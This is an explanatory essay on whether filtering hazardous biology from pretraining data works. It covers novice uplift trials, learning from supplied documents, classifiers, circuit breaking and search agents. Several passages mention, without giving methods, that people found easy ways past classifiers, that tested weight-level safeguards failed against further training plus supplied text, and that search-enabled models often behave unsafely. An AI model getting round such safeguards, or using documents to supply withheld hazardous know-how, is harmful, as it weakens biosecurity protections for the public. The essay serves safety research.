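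This is convincing when the question is easy to answer from the document, but less so when the document is long or technical. The person who learned Kalamang spent more than ten hours reading the grammar, and a model can use the same book in minutes. A public hazardous paper may likewise be useless to someone who can't follow it. To measure what the model adds, researchers would have to compare people who have only the documents with people who also have a model.

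In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had language models. Both groups worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks that can be done at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so searching the web wasn't a full substitute for having a model. But the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the models' stored knowledge, which filtering the training data could reduce, and how much came from their skill at explaining and combining what was already online.

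### A laboratory trial with novices

Documents also leave out much of what a person needs to know in a laboratory, such as how to keep a culture free of contamination or recognize unhealthy cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much models help with this. It reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

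The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them written protocols or told them which materials to use. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but not language models, while 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added near the end. The developers' safety classifiers were turned off.

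The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is too small to be meaningful alone, since two more successes in the group with models would have reversed it.

The other results slightly favored the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing the results, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have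 mildly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the central tasks, but at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial can't show whether someone could do all this alone.

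Some of the difficulties came from the models and some from the people using them. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials for cloning, which a novice may not recognize. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because technique is easier to show than to describe. The argument from practical skill also has limits, because people can learn some of this skill from public videos. More than half of the group without models managed cell culture, a higher share than Hong and colleagues had expected.

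The trial suggests a limit on how much filtering can achieve. The participants' models could draw on both stored knowledge and the internet, yet they added at most a modest amount to what novices could do in the laboratory. A filter can't remove more help than a model gives, so filtering those models further would have made little difference to these participants. The limit is probably higher for computer work, judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, and for experts, who can spot a bad answer. It may also be higher for newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, and no similar laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

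### Monitoring requests and giving trusted users more

On a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's computers, filtering can make misuse easier to detect. A user of an unfiltered model might get hazardous information with a short, vaguely worded question. If the model lacks the information, the user has to supply a text that contains it, and a classifier can check that text before the model answers. Filtering and a classifier therefore protect better together than either does alone. However, O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to stop many attacks but not all, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways past such defenses.

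Nobody can monitor a model that runs on the user's own computer, so a developer who publishes the weights has to build any protection into them. The main candidate so far is circuit breaking, which can stop a model from using a hazardous passage. But none of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied text. Learning from context is therefore a bigger problem for open-weight models, which are also where filtering matters most.

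For hosted models, the ability to learn from documents can even be an advantage. In another footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone the same filtered model and give only trusted users, such as vetted virologists, access to a library of the missing material. How well this works depends on how well documents can replace training. A filtered model that can only look things up in the library would be a much worse assistant for virologists than an unfiltered one. If the library lets the model do everything an unfiltered model can, the virologists lose nothing, but anyone else with copies of the same documents could give the model the same abilities.

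A company could instead keep two models, one for trusted users, an option that *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) considers. It might not have to pretrain both from scratch. In the study, filtering viral data from the training of a protein model with 3 billion weights made its predictions about viral proteins worse, with an average correlation with laboratory results 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. After further training on the withheld data, there was no measurable difference between the two models. Retraining costs more than opening a library, but it doesn't depend on how well the model learns from context.

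### Agents that find their own documents

Many models can now work as agents, searching the web, reading what they find and deciding what to look for next. This weakens the reply that a person with the documents doesn't need the model, because the person no longer has to find the documents, or even know they exist. O'Brien and colleagues recognize the problem and cite evidence that models with search tools often fail to behave safely.

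Agents may also avoid some of the difficulties in the novice studies. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. An agent that plans its own searches depends less on a novice's questions. It can't do physical lab work, so this helps mainly with planning and other computer work.

A filtered agent has a harder job than the filtered models in the biology test, though, because it has to think of the right search terms in a field it barely knows, reject documents that are wrong, and combine the rest. The errors in CL-bench suggest that models would often make mistakes even after finding the right documents. Nobody seems to have compared filtered and unfiltered models as agents, and doing so would probably be a better way to measure the value of filtering than asking another set of questions about abstracts.

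A company that hosts an agent can screen the pages the agent retrieves, just as it can screen documents that users attach. When someone runs an agent on downloaded weights, the only outsiders who might notice anything are the operators of search engines and websites, who see separate queries without the purpose behind them.

### What developers say they filter

How much this matters for current models depends on what their developers removed from the training data, about which they have published little. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements in 2025 and found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had explained precisely what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked whether the filtering worked. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported such details for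 their experiment, but only for models trained to test filtering.

Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much since. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers do some basic filtering. Later that year, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that model cards, which developers publish to describe their models, often omit how much data was filtered and how much computation the filtering used.

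One recent exception is only partly informative. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company filtered out duplicates, explicit content and personal data, and postponed detection tailored to particular harms. Anyone can download Beam's roughly 500 billion weights, and its million-token context window can hold several books the length of the Kalamang grammar.

Measuring either gap requires an unfiltered model of the same design and size to compare with the filtered one, so better reports would help but wouldn't be enough. For the largest models, only the developers can afford to train such a pair, and they would have to create the model that filtering is meant to avoid.
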